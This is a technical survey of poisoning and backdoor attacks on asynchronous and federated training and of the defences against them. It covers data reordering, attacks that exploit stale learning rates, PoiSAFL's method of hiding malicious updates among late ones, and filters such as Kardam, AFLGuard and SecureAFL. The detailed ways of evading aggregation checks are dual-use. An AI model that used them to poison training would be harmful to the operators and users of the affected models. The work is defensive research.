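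When Shumailov and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, changing only the order of whole batches reduced accuracy from 90.5% to about 79%. Sorting individual images into new batches kept accuracy close to random guessing. They also planted a backdoor by choosing natural images whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned ones. When the attacker had access to the model, the backdoor worked on up to 91% of marked images, compared with more than 99% for ordinary poisoned data. The backdoor attack goes beyond reordering because it can repeat some images and omit others.

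These experiments confirm that an attacker can poison a model without false data. The attacks also work on ordinary SGD with a single worker, so the problem is not limited to asynchronous training. Synchronising workers with a barrier therefore does not stop an attacker who controls the order of the data.

Brief control over the order may achieve little. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose the first 100 of 60,000 images of handwritten digits to do as much harm as possible and left the rest alone. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.0% instead of 95.9%, in a single run of each. Adding 200 artificial images lowered accuracy much further, to between 86% and 88% in most cases.

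### Which defences stop which version

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues discuss several defences but did not test them. The account below is based on their reasoning and on the definition of staleness used for late updates.

| Defence | Outdated learning rate | Outdated rate with an uneven batch | Aligned updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads wait for each other after every epoch | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
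| One central learning rate | Stops it | Stops it | No effect |
| Limit on staleness | No effect | Little effect | Little effect, unless the limit also rejects ordinary updates |

If threads wait for each other after every epoch, none of them can keep using an old learning rate after it drops. The slowdown is moderate because, with 50,000 images and batches of 64, a thread waits once every 782 batches instead of after each one. But an attacker can still prepare and apply aligned updates within the last epoch, since these need no long pause.

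A central learning rate has a similar effect. In many systems, the server applies the current learning rate to each gradient it receives. If the host pauses a thread when the rate is 0.1 and releases it when the rate is 0.001, the server multiplies the thread's gradient by 0.001, as it does every other gradient at that point. Pausing the server itself would stop all training. Chiron, a system for private training in SGX enclaves, keeps the learning rate in the workers to reduce the server's workload, which makes it vulnerable to all three versions of the attack. If several servers share the model and each keeps its own learning rate, pausing one of them might work like pausing a thread. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues leave this case open.

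Limits on staleness miss the outdated learning rate because the thread can read the newest weights after it resumes. Its gradient is then fresh, so FedAsync would not scale down its update. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also consider restarting a thread's calculation if the other threads have made too many updates in the meantime. The restarted thread might lose its uneven batch if it had to draw a new one, but it would keep its old learning rate, so its steps would still be 100 times too large.

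They suggest that a staleness limit smaller than the number of paused threads might stop aligned updates, although it would need careful tuning. That tuning may be impossible. When N threads apply gradients from the same version one after another, the last gradient has a staleness of N − 1. N cannot be larger than n, the number of busy threads, and honest updates have an average staleness of n − 1. A limit low enough to reject the aligned updates would therefore also reject many ordinary ones.

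Robust aggregation does not fit this setting either, because the host schedules all the workers, not just a minority. Cyclades, a framework that runs asynchronous training in a fixed order, would defeat these attacks, but it relies on updates that change only a few weights, so it doesn't suit neural networks. Shuffling the data in a way that hides all memory accesses would make uneven batches harder to find, but the overhead is very high for large datasets, and it would not stop attacks meant only to lower accuracy.

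### From threads to machines on a network

An outdated learning rate is also dangerous in other systems where workers keep their own rate. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues note that this includes training between peers, and it probably also includes systems where workers take several local steps before reporting. If a worker starts its local steps at an old, high learning rate, the pseudo-gradient it sends can be far too long. The server could prevent this by sending the current rate with each model version, or by limiting the length of every update, as Throttle does. Threads that write directly to shared memory have no server to check their updates.

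An attacker could also produce aligned updates over a network by holding back messages from honest workers and releasing them together. Each message would be correctly signed and contain a correct gradient. The attacker could not hide a message's age from a server that records which model version each worker downloaded, but the argument about limits on staleness applies here too.

Other parts of the attack depend on a shared computer. A network operator cannot pause a worker between two chosen instructions, see which images it reads or shut down training straight after a malicious update. But in federated learning the operator may not have to wait for an uneven batch, because some workers hold mostly one kind of data, so all their updates are uneven.

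Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, showed that an attacker can find these workers even when all traffic is encrypted. The attacker joins training as an ordinary worker, receives the shared model after each round and measures the model's loss on the chosen class. Workers that often take part in rounds where this loss falls probably hold examples of the class. After 30 rounds, the attacker starts blocking their updates. In the tests below, 15 workers held examples of the chosen class, out of 100 workers for the digits task and 60 for the other two tasks.

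| Task | Accuracy on the chosen class, no attack | 5 random workers blocked | 5 selected workers blocked | 15 selected workers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 80% | 82% | 78% | 71% |
| Clothing images | 55% | 53% | 38% | 1% |
| Text topics | 53% | 54% | 6% | 0% |

Blocking the right five workers almost erased a topic from the text model, while blocking random workers had little effect. Overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average, so a general accuracy test could easily miss the attack. The digits were less affected because the attacker identified fewer of the right workers.

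Severi and colleagues blocked updates in synchronous rounds rather than delaying them. If an asynchronous server rejects updates above a certain age, delaying an update can have the same result as blocking it, because the attacker only has to hold the message until the server discards it. If the server accepts late updates, they can disturb the model instead, and *FLINT* reports that the harm from jamming a chosen worker's radio can persist after the jamming ends.

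As a defence, Severi and colleagues had the server identify workers whose updates improve accuracy on the targeted class and select them more often. In another test on text, blocking five workers had cut accuracy on the targeted class from 87% to 17%, and this defence raised it to 96%. The server must know which class to protect and have examples of it. It must also choose which workers take part in each round, and a server that accepts updates as they arrive does not do this.

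## Hiding malicious updates among late ones

Attackers can also take advantage of delays they do not cause. When a server accepts late updates, honest workers start from different versions of the model, so their updates differ more from each other. The server has to tolerate these differences to avoid rejecting honest workers, so it will probably also accept a malicious update that stands out no more than the most delayed honest one. Pang and colleagues built PoiSAFL, an attack on semi-synchronous training, around this idea.

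Earlier attacks also hid malicious updates among honest ones. *SoK* describes one called A Little Is Enough (LIE), in which malicious workers move each weight a limited number of standard deviations from the honest average. In another, MinMax, they push their update as far as they can while keeping it closer to every honest update than the two most distant honest updates are to each other. If the spread of honest updates doubles, both attacks can shift the model about twice as far. PoiSAFL uses the extra spread that delay creates, and it also evades checks that measure more than distance.

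### How late updates provide cover

Suppose the model is a single number, currently 4, and the loss is w²/2. Workers send whole models, and local training moves each worker's copy about a fifth of the way towards the minimum at 0. With a barrier, five honest workers all start from 4 and send values near 3.2. In a semi-synchronous buffer, three of them start from 4 and again send values near 3.2. The other two start from older versions, 5 and 7, and send 4 and 5.6. If two malicious workers send 5.28, their value is closer to the current model than the honest 5.6 and has a lower loss.

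| Scheme | Honest models | Median | Median with two malicious models at 5.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Semi-synchronous | 3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 4.0, 5.6 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

With the barrier, the malicious models are obvious outliers and hardly change the median. In the buffer, they raise the median to 4, so the model stops improving. A distance limit strict enough to reject 5.28 would also reject the honest 5.6.

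### Comparing the three schemes

Pang and colleagues first tested whether honest updates differ more in semi-synchronous training. They divided FashionMNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of clothing in ten classes, evenly among 60 simulated workers and trained for 150 rounds. When they plotted the updates from one round without an attack, the semi-synchronous ones were much more scattered than the synchronous ones. Since the workers held similar data, the updates probably differed because the workers started from different versions of the model.

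In *AsyncFilter*, Kang and Li (2024) found a similar pattern with 500 workers training on handwritten digits. Updates with the same staleness clustered together. Even when workers held similar data, updates from different model versions differed more from each other than honest updates differed from poisoned ones.

In a second test, Pang and colleagues made the slowest 20% of workers malicious from round 100 onwards. These workers either trained on false labels or reversed the signs of their models' weights. Both attacks did more harm in semi-synchronous training than in asynchronous training. Pang and colleagues attribute this difference to slow workers contributing more often in a semi-synchronous system over the same number of rounds.

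But an asynchronous round contains only one update, while a semi-synchronous round contains a whole buffer. In the paper's main experiments, workers take between 1 and 6 units of time per update, with ten workers at each speed, and the server empties its buffer after every unit, so a buffer holds about 25 updates. In 50 rounds, the 12 slowest workers would send about 100 malicious updates to the semi-synchronous server but only about 4 to the asynchronous one. That is about 8% of all updates in both cases, and over the same length of time both servers would receive about the same number of malicious updates. The test therefore doesn't show that semi-synchronous training is more vulnerable in general.

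It also has little to do with how PoiSAFL works, because PoiSAFL makes all its workers report as often as the fastest honest ones. Pang and colleagues tested PoiSAFL itself only on semi-synchronous training, so its effect on the other two schemes is unknown.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

In each round, the attacker looks for malicious models that damage the next version as much as possible without exceeding two limits. Let m be a malicious model, w(t) the current shared model, L the loss, and w_old an honest model as stale as the stalest ones the server accepts. The problem is then:

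minimise the probability that w(t+1) labels examples correctly, subject to L(m) ≤ β L(w_old) and ‖m − w(t)‖ ≤ γ ‖w_old − w(t)‖

The attacker cannot see honest workers' models, so it uses an old model from one of its own workers as w_old. In the experiments γ was 0.8, so malicious models had to stay closer to the current model than the stalest honest one. The limit on loss was looser, with β = 2.5. Pang and colleagues chose this value after testing values from 1 to 8 against one of the defences. The attack was weaker at 1, so PoiSAFL was strongest when malicious models could exceed the honest range of losses.

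The two limits, together with the way the attacker trains its models, evade three kinds of check:

- **Similarity.** These checks reject models that are far from the others or from a trusted reference. The limit on distance keeps malicious models within the range of late honest ones.
- **Performance.** These checks reject models with a high loss on test data held by the server. The limit on loss keeps malicious models from looking much worse than a late honest model.
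- **Prediction entropy.** Entropy measures how uncertain a model's predictions are. With ten classes, a model that considers every class equally likely has an entropy of 3.3 bits, while one that gives 97% to one class and divides the rest evenly has 0.3 bits. Earlier attacks often calculate the malicious weights directly, which tends to produce uncertain predictions. PoiSAFL trains its models on real data, so they make confident predictions even when these are wrong.

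Pang and colleagues also tested the attack with individual parts removed. Without the limit on distance, it did little damage against AFLGuard, a defence that compares each update with one computed from trusted data. The attack had almost no effect on defences that check performance or entropy without the step that keeps the loss low.

Giving late updates less weight doesn't help, because the malicious updates are not late. Each malicious worker starts from the newest version of the model and sends its update before the server creates the next one. The server correctly records the lowest possible staleness and gives the update full weight, although the malicious model may be almost as far from the current one as a very late honest model.

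Prompt reporting also increases the attacker's share of the updates. At the speeds in the main experiments, 12 malicious workers out of 60 would supply almost 40% of each buffer. Pang and colleagues count staleness from 1, and their standard server weights updates in inverse proportion to staleness. Under that rule, these 12 workers would have about half of the total weight.

### Results on three image tasks

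The main experiments used 60 workers, 12 of them malicious, and the attack ran for the last 50 rounds. The tasks were the clothing images, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy PoiSAFL removed under eight defences, with the figure for the most damaging of six earlier attacks in brackets. All results are averages over three runs.

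| Defence | What it relies on | Clothing, similar data | Clothing, uneven data | Signs, similar data | Signs, uneven data | CIFAR-10, similar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Similarity | 58.8 (7.1) | 65.8 (8.2) | 23.8 (3.0) | 17.4 (5.9) | 56.7 (14.8) |
| Trimmed mean | Similarity | 36.2 (11.8) | 22.3 (22.2) | 16.8 (2.9) | 18.6 (5.9) | 31.5 (18.1) |
| Norm clipping | A cap on size | 12.7 (2.3) | 78.5 (0.5) | 23.2 (9.1) | 11.6 (0.6) | 15.4 (13.7) |
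| FLARE | Similarity in one layer | 22.9 (21.8) | 29.4 (19.9) | 16.3 (22.8) | 15.4 (26.1) | 21.6 (46.5) |
| AFLGuard | Similarity to a trusted update | 17.6 (0.2) | 20.2 (1.6) | 15.7 (0.4) | 8.2 (8.1) | 14.1 (7.7) |
| LFR | Loss | 47.8 (0.6) | 51.2 (1.7) | 11.0 (0.2) | 12.2 (4.7) | 30.1 (18.7) |
| Efilter | Entropy | 48.4 (4.9) | 77.9 (17.8) | 14.2 (1.8) | 19.9 (5.3) | 35.6 (8.6) |
| Sageflow | Entropy and loss | 28.2 (0.9) | 60.9 (1.6) | 11.0 (1.1) | 14.6 (2.5) | 17.2 (1.1) |

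PoiSAFL was the most damaging attack in 37 of the 40 cases, although two of these were nearly ties. Under norm clipping with uneven clothing data, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 10%, no better than guessing. The three exceptions all involved FLARE, which compares the outputs of the second-to-last layer. PoiSAFL limits the distance between whole models, so how closely a malicious model resembles honest ones in any single layer depends partly on chance.

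An attacker that knows the defence can do more damage because it can ignore any limit the defence doesn't check. When workers held similar clothing images, this attack cut accuracy by about 79 points under five of the eight defences, again leaving the model no better than chance. AFLGuard limited the drop to 38 points on that task and 25 on CIFAR-10, but it needs trusted data that resemble the workers' own.

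The comparison with earlier attacks favours PoiSAFL. Malicious workers in the earlier attacks reported at their normal speeds, so they supplied only around 20% of each buffer, compared with almost 40% for PoiSAFL. The best possible error bound for a robust rule, f/(n − 2f), is about 1.7 with PoiSAFL's share and about 0.4 with the earlier attacks' share. Part of PoiSAFL's advantage may therefore come from reporting more often rather than from hiding better. The paper doesn't include an experiment in which malicious workers report equally often under every attack, which would separate the two effects.

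Pang and colleagues also gave the earlier attacks no access to honest updates, although several of them were designed to use such information. This restriction is realistic, but it weakens those attacks. When Gao and colleagues gave attackers full knowledge of all updates in asynchronous training, MinMax raised Sageflow's error rate on clothing images from 14% to 90%. In the PoiSAFL experiments, no earlier attack raised Sageflow's error rate on that task by more than 1.6 points. The settings also differ in other ways, including when the attack starts.

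### Which assumptions matter

**Share of workers.** To control 20% of the workers, an attacker would need 12 of 60 hospitals, or 200,000 of a million phones. This is hard when an operator checks who joins, but easier when one participant can register many fake (Sybil) identities. Malicious workers report so often that they would supply more than half of each buffer once they made up just under 30% of the workers. Pang and colleagues report that PoiSAFL completely disrupted the model when malicious workers were a large share, up to 40%. At 40%, they would supply over 60% of the updates, which is more than the median or trimmed mean can withstand, whether or not the attack is well hidden.

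The attacker has to prepare all its models in less time than the fastest honest worker needs to train one. Honest workers make one pass over their data, while each malicious model can take up to 15 rounds of training. If each round is also one pass, 12 models could require up to 180 passes in the time the fastest honest worker makes one. An attacker with a data centre could do this against phones that train small image classifiers. It would be much harder against workers that use powerful accelerators to train a large language model.

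This assumption is important because a slower attacker would supply fewer updates and lose the benefit of low staleness. A server might also notice if previously slow workers suddenly began to report in every round. The attacker could avoid this by sending quick, harmless updates from the start.

**Knowledge of participation rates.** PoiSAFL assumes that the attacker can see how often every worker takes part, and so knows the highest staleness in the system. Servers don't usually share this with workers. But the attacker needs only a rough estimate, which it could get from a published age limit or by running some of its own workers slowly. The attack also did significant damage with maximum staleness set to 3, 6 or 9, so this assumption probably weakens the result less than the other two.

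The damage grew with maximum staleness, as one would expect if late updates provide cover. However, Pang and colleagues seem, from the set-up, to have raised the maximum by making some honest workers slower. That would also have raised the malicious share of each buffer, from about 29% to 39% and then 45%, so the extra cover may not be the only cause. More uneven data also made the attack stronger. This supports the main argument more directly, because uneven data increase the differences between honest updates without changing how often any worker reports.

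### Whether well-hidden updates can do harm

Some researchers argue that an update which looks normal cannot do much damage. Kang and Li do not count an attack as successful if the malicious update is closer to the average than honest updates trained on unusual data. In the tests in *PoCQ* (2026), four malicious workers added random noise to their updates. At low noise levels the paper's check caught at most 13% of the malicious updates, but a model trained without the check was about as accurate at a low noise level as at twice that level. *PoCQ* concludes that averaging with 16 honest updates absorbs noise too weak to detect.

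This holds for random noise, which largely cancels out. Over 50 rounds, random pushes of equal size typically add up to about 7 (√50) times a single push, whereas pushes in the same direction would add up to 50 times. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that many earlier attacks perform poorly because their effects cancel out across rounds, and they designed an attack that keeps its direction. PoiSAFL also does this, by making all its malicious models resemble the same harmful model in every round.

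Kang and Li's results also show that small changes can be harmful. On CINIC-10, a larger relative of CIFAR-10, LIE reduced the accuracy of plain buffered training from 56.0% to 26.3%, although it had almost no effect on handwritten digits. Their filter restored accuracy to 53.2%, so the harmful updates could still be detected in that case.

### What defenders have answered

The most direct response is to stop comparing fresh updates with late ones. Kang and Li's filter, which predates PoiSAFL, compares each update only with others of the same staleness. In the example with single numbers, the malicious 5.28 is fresh, so it would stand out because the filter would compare it with 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not with the late 5.6.

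PoiSAFL could still cause problems for such a filter because all its workers are in the freshest group. At the speeds in the main experiments, that group would contain 12 malicious updates and only seven to nine honest ones per round. Kang and Li's filter also averages over earlier rounds, which might protect it for a while if the attack starts late, but nobody seems to have tested this.

In *FedHAN* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a semi-synchronous server instead compares a worker's update with the global update from the version the worker started from. *Defense Strategies against Poisoning Attacks in Semi-Asynchronous Federated Learning* also observes that delay makes honest late updates hard to distinguish from malicious ones, and uses the model's history to predict what a late update should look like. Both approaches could make it somewhat harder for PoiSAFL to hide malicious updates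 among late ones, since they compare a fresh update with what is expected of a fresh one.

Pang and colleagues suggest comparing only parts of the models, because PoiSAFL controls the overall distance, but they warn that this may reject honest late models. *Byzantine-Robust Asynchronous Federated Learning via Feature Fingerprinting* (Shen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' internal representations of data instead of their weights. Under five attacks, the average error rate with this method was 0.42 times that of other defences. The method needs public data to train a reference model.

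Pang and colleagues also suggest using only a random selection of the updates at each staleness level. This would reduce the number of malicious updates per round, but it would also discard honest work and could lower accuracy when there is no attack. If every worker had the same influence over time, the malicious share would fall from almost 40% to 20%, but training would lose much of the benefit of fast honest workers.

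Few defences have been tested directly against PoiSAFL so far. Gao and colleagues list it as a defence in their 2026 paper, and it is not among the ten attacks they used to test their own method. That method held up well against an attack designed to evade it, with error rising from 12% to 18% on clothing images and from 23% to 35% on CIFAR-10. But their simulated server picked workers at random, so malicious workers could not gain influence by reporting more often, as they do in PoiSAFL.

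## Defences that judge each update as it arrives

A server that applies each update on arrival has no group of updates in which a malicious one could stand out. Comparing a new update with the last few received may not help because, as *Zeno++* points out, one Byzantine worker may have sent all of them. Researchers have therefore tried comparing each update with the worker's own earlier updates, a gradient computed on data the server trusts, or the shared model itself.

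### The worker's own past

An honest worker's gradient changes gradually as the model changes. With the loss w²/2, for example, moving w by 1 changes the gradient by 1. If a worker's gradient jumps while the model has barely moved, something is probably wrong.

Kardam, whose frequency filter limits how often each worker can contribute, was the first asynchronous method to use this idea. For each worker, it divides the change between the worker's last two gradients by the distance between the two model versions they came from. When a new gradient arrives, the server divides the change from the last gradient it applied, from any worker, by the distance the model moved in that step. It rejects the new gradient if this ratio exceeds most of the workers' own ratios. With ten workers and f = 3, the cut-off is the 70th percentile. Kardam also multiplies accepted gradients by a weight that falls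 with staleness τ, such as e^(−0.2τ), which is 0.09 for τ = 12. Damaskinos and colleagues found that without such a weight, training diverged when delays averaged 12 versions.

A percentile rule rejects some updates even if every worker is honest. With these settings and no attackers, Kardam discarded 19.6% or 27.9% of updates, depending on which weight it used.

Tests of Kardam under attack have given conflicting results. In one test by Damaskinos and colleagues, three of the ten workers reversed their gradients and multiplied them by 10, and Kardam rejected all of these gradients. In *AFLGuard*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested the same manipulation on handwritten digits with 20% of workers malicious, and Kardam's error rate rose to 90%. In *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, Kardam failed to converge under one attack, however many Byzantine workers it was set to expect.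 Different implementations may explain part of the conflict, since Fang and colleagues describe Kardam's cut-off as the median, which is stricter than the original rule.

SecureAFL, the 2026 method by Gao and colleagues, compares each worker only with itself. If the worker computed its previous update from version s, the ratio is

ratio = ‖g(w(t−τ)) − g(w(s))‖ / ‖w(t−τ) − w(s)‖

The server records every ratio and accepts the update if its ratio is no higher than the 80th percentile of all ratios so far. For example, suppose the loss is w²/2 and w has moved from 4 to 3 to 2. A worker computed its previous update at w = 4 and its new one at w = 3. Real gradients are noisy, so suppose the 80th percentile is 1.3.

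| Worker | Previous update | New update | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4 | 3 | 1 | Accepted |
| Honest before, now reverses its gradient | 4 | −3 | 7 | Rejected |
| Has always reversed its gradients | −4 | −3 | 1 | Accepted |

The filter misses the last worker because reversing both gradients leaves the size of their difference unchanged. Adding the same harmful vector to every update would not change the ratio either. The filter detects changes in behaviour, so it can miss a worker that was malicious from the start. It still seems to help against such workers. In a test on clothing images where attackers reversed their gradients from the first round, the filter alone reduced the error rate from 41% to 20%, perhaps because it also removes the most erratic updates from all workers.

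### Estimates for absent workers

SecureAFL does not apply an accepted update directly. First it estimates what every other worker would send if it computed a gradient from the current model. For worker k, whose last update came from version s, the estimate is

ĝₖ = gₖ(w(s)) + Hₖ [w(t) − w(s)]

Hₖ is a matrix that describes how the worker's gradient changes with the weights. Calculating it exactly would take far too much computation, so the server uses the standard L-BFGS method to approximate its effect from the last three changes in the model and in the worker's updates. The server then takes the coordinate-wise median of the new update and all the estimates. If the filter has rejected the update, the server uses only the estimates.

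In the next example, the model has moved from 5 to 2 in steps of 1, and A has just reported. The workers hold slightly different data, so their gradients differ a little. Hₖ is 1 for the honest workers and −1 for E, which reverses its gradients.

| Worker | Last update | Computed at | Value the server uses at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | w = 3 | 3, as received |
| B | 5.2 | w = 5 | 5.2 − 3 = 2.2 |
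| C | 3.9 | w = 4 | 3.9 − 2 = 1.9 |
| D | 3 | w = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| E (malicious) | −4 | w = 4 | −4 + 2 = −2 |

The median is 2, which is the gradient at the current model. A's late update alone would have been 50% too large. The server needs a median rather than a mean because the estimate for E is as malicious as E's real updates. This design also restores one of the barrier's guarantees, because each worker has one value in the median however often it reports.

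The defence then depends on the estimates, which are rough. Gao and colleagues measured the distance between estimated and true updates as a share of the true update's length. It fell from 0.81 early in training to 0.59 at the end, compared with 1 for an estimate that is always zero. One reason may be that the estimates partly build on each other, because the paper defines a worker's recent changes using its estimated updates for any rounds in which it did not report. With 50 workers reporting at random, 94% of them will have missed all of the last three rounds.

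Gao and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed, again on clothing images. When the server ignored all the updates it received and used only estimates, the error rate without an attack was 41%, compared with 12% for the full method. Under an attack designed with knowledge of SecureAFL, the full method's error rate was 18%. It rose to 35% with a mean instead of the median, and to 90% without either the filter or the estimates. Lowering the filter's cut-off to the 40th percentile, which should reject most updates, raised the error rate without an attack only from 12% to 13%.

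The estimates require storing three past changes per worker, each as large as the model. For 50 workers and a small network with 140,000 weights, this takes little memory, and a round took 0.03 seconds instead of 0.02. For the same number of workers and a language model with a billion weights, the records would take up about 600 gigabytes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the server also learns more about each worker, and they suggest adding secure aggregation. It is hard to see how this would work, since the filter needs each worker's individual update.

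### Trusted data held by the server

A server with some clean data of its own can check whether an update would improve the model. In its original form, the test in *Zeno++* measures how much the update would reduce the loss on this data and subtracts a penalty for the update's length. Measuring the loss for every update is slow, so the final version computes a gradient v on the trusted data from time to time and compares updates with that. It rescales each update g to the length of v and accepts it if

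η⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −ηε

Here ⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product, which is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction, and ρ and ε are settings. Because g now has the same length as v, the condition is equivalent to a limit on the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine ≥ ρ/η − ε/‖v‖²

If ρ and ε are both 0, an update passes if it points at most 90 degrees away from v. A positive ε loosens the test as training progresses and gradients shrink. With ρ/η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the minimum cosine between the update and v is 0.09 when v has length 1 but −0.9 when v has length 0.1, so almost any direction passes. The rescaling limits the damage because it makes every accepted update as short as v.

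AFLGuard also compares updates with a trusted gradient v, but it checks direction and length together and does not rescale. It accepts an update if

‖g − v‖ ≤ λ‖v‖

Fang and colleagues set λ to 1.5 or 1.8. If v is 2 and λ is 1.5, the server accepts anything from −1 to 5, including a reversed update half as long as v. Honest updates normally outweigh these. If honest workers send 2 and malicious ones send −1, the model moves the right way on average until two thirds of the updates are malicious. But if 30% of workers are malicious, they could reach that share by reporting five times as often as the others.

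The paper includes a proof that AFLGuard tolerates any number of malicious workers. However, the proof's error bound shrinks over time only if λ is below 1, in which case the server never accepts a reversed update. The proof therefore does not cover the settings in the experiments. In tests under five attacks, a λ of 0.5 led to a high error rate because the server rejected many honest updates.

AFLGuard did much better than Zeno++ on CIFAR-10 with 20% of workers malicious and 100 trusted examples. Its error rate was 26% without an attack and 36% under an attack tailored to it, compared with 41% and 82% for Zeno++. The gap between the two was small on handwritten digits, as long as the trusted examples resembled the workers' data. Fang and colleagues then made the trusted set less representative by increasing the share of one digit. The table shows error rates.

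| Share of one digit in the trusted data | Zeno++, no attack | Zeno++, tailored attack | AFLGuard, no attack | AFLGuard, tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
| 50% | 8% | 10% | 6% | 7% |
| 80% | 55% | 88% | 6% | 10% |
| 100% | 88% | 90% | 11% | 12% |

Surprisingly, AFLGuard still works when all its trusted images show the same digit, probably because λ is large. At λ = 1.5, any update less than half as long as v passes, whatever its direction, so an unrepresentative v does not block short honest updates. The test was also easier than it looks, because Fang and colleagues chose λ using another 200 clean examples that matched the workers' data.

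Researchers disagree about whether a server can have trusted data. Cox, Mălan and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning*, call having such data a strong assumption and a problem for privacy. Fang and colleagues argue that a company can afford to collect a small set, as Google could from its employees for a phone keyboard. *Zeno++* suggests getting the data from a trusted third party, or from a few trusted workers who add noise to it before sharing it. Such a set is too small to replace the workers' data. Training on the 100 trusted digits alone gave an error rate of 21%.

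### Direction relative to the shared model

In AsyncDefender, published by Yulong Bai and colleagues in 2025, the server weights each update by its cosine similarity to the global model, according to Gao and colleagues. The method needs neither trusted data nor estimates.

However, the model's weights do not show which way they should move. At w = 2, the weight should decrease if the minimum is at 0 but increase if it is at 5. Gao and colleagues object that an attacker can craft malicious updates that are well aligned with the model. This is easy because every worker has a recent copy of it. Suppose an attacker wants to move the model a distance of 1 in a harmful direction at right angles to its weights. This update alone has a cosine of 0. Adding a component of length 2 along the weights raises the cosine to 0.89 and leaves the harmful part unchanged. A limit on the update's length would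 make this attack less effective, since the added component would take up most of the permitted length.

In tests by Gao and colleagues, AsyncDefender's error rate rose from 26% without an attack to 66% under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, and from 50% to 93% on CIFAR-100.

### How SecureAFL performed

Gao and colleagues tested SecureAFL against ten attacks on five datasets: clothing images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes of images) and Udacity (predicting a car's steering angle from camera images). They compared it with seven other methods: plain asynchronous SGD, Kardam, Zeno++, AFLGuard, AsyncDefender, BASGD and Sageflow. The last two collect updates before judging them. The tests used 10 workers on Tiny-ImageNet and Udacity and 50 on the other datasets, with 20% of workers malicious from the first round. The next table shows error rates, except for Udacity, where it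 shows the root mean squared error. The adaptive attack was designed with knowledge of SecureAFL.

| Dataset | SecureAFL, no attack | SecureAFL, most damaging attack | SecureAFL, adaptive attack | Plain SGD, adaptive attack | Best other defence, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 12% | 18% (adaptive, and a scaled-up backdoor) | 18% | 90% | 33% (Zeno++) |
| CIFAR-10 | 23% | 35% (adaptive) | 35% | 86% | 32% (Zeno++) |
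| CIFAR-100 | 43% | 56% (adaptive) | 56% | 94% | 83% (Zeno++) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 58% | 66% (reversed signs) | 62% | 60% | 63% (Kardam, BASGD) |
| Udacity | 0.17 | 0.18 (random noise) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.20 (BASGD) |

SecureAFL also kept all five backdoor attacks from working on more than 10% of marked images on any dataset. With plain SGD, the attacks worked on 88% to 100% of marked images on CIFAR-10.

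These results are strong, but Gao and colleagues were testing their own method, SecureAFL. Zeno++ did slightly better than SecureAFL under the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, that attack did not harm plain SGD, so SecureAFL's result there is little evidence of robustness. On the other image sets, the attack harmed most of the other methods more than SecureAFL, its intended target, which suggests that a better adaptive attack may exist. Minghong Fang helped to develop both AFLGuard and SecureAFL, and in each paper the newest method performed best. Without an attack, AFLGuard's error rate on clothing images was 2 points above plain SGD's in the AFLGuard paper but 10 points above it in the SecureAFL paper.

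Gao and colleagues varied the malicious share from 10% to 40% on clothing images. SecureAFL's error rate rose more slowly than the others' and was still the lowest at 40%. This is probably due largely to the median. The server records the ratios of rejected updates too, so if 40% of all recorded ratios were malicious and higher than every honest one, the 80th percentile would fall in the middle of the malicious ratios. About half of the malicious updates would then pass the filter.

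They also raised the maximum delay from 5 to 50 versions. SecureAFL's error rate stayed low, while Kardam's rose sharply under random noise once delays exceeded 20. They report that AFLGuard also became notably worse, although Fang and colleagues had found it almost unaffected by the same delays on handwritten digits.

In this simulation, the server picks a worker at random each round and gives it a randomly chosen old version of the model. With 50 workers, each therefore reports about once every 50 rounds, and none is consistently slow. If a worker reported only once every 1,000 rounds, its estimate would have to account for a much larger change in the model, and nobody seems to have tested how well that works.

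When Gao and colleagues made the workers' data more uneven in a further test, Zeno++ and AFLGuard became vulnerable even to simple attacks, while SecureAFL remained stable. Shen and colleagues are more sceptical of the whole approach, arguing that differences in data and devices undermine both comparisons between models and checks of a worker's consistency over time.

### What the tests make of late and repeated updates

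Kardam's ratio can be high for an honest worker just because its gradient is late. Suppose the gradient at w equals w, and the server has just applied a gradient of 2.2 and moved the model from 2.2 to 2. A fresh gradient of 2 has a ratio of 0.2/0.2 = 1, but an honest one computed at w = 3 has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so Kardam would probably reject it. SecureAFL avoids this by dividing by the distance between the model versions the worker used, which gives a ratio of 1 at any delay in this example.

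With noisy gradients, SecureAFL's filter may even favour slow workers. If random batches alone change a gradient by 0.1, they can add as much as 2 to the ratio when the model has moved by 0.05 since the worker's last update, but at most 0.1 when it has moved by 1. The model moves less between a fast worker's updates, so a fast worker is more likely to exceed the limit.

Zeno++ and AFLGuard instead test whether the update still helps. In the earlier example of divergence, the model was at −0.5 when a gradient of 1 arrived from w = 1 and pushed it further from the minimum. The server's own gradient at −0.5 would be −0.5, so both tests would rightly reject the late gradient, even though the worker is honest. They can also reject a useful update, late or not, from a worker whose data look nothing like the trusted set.

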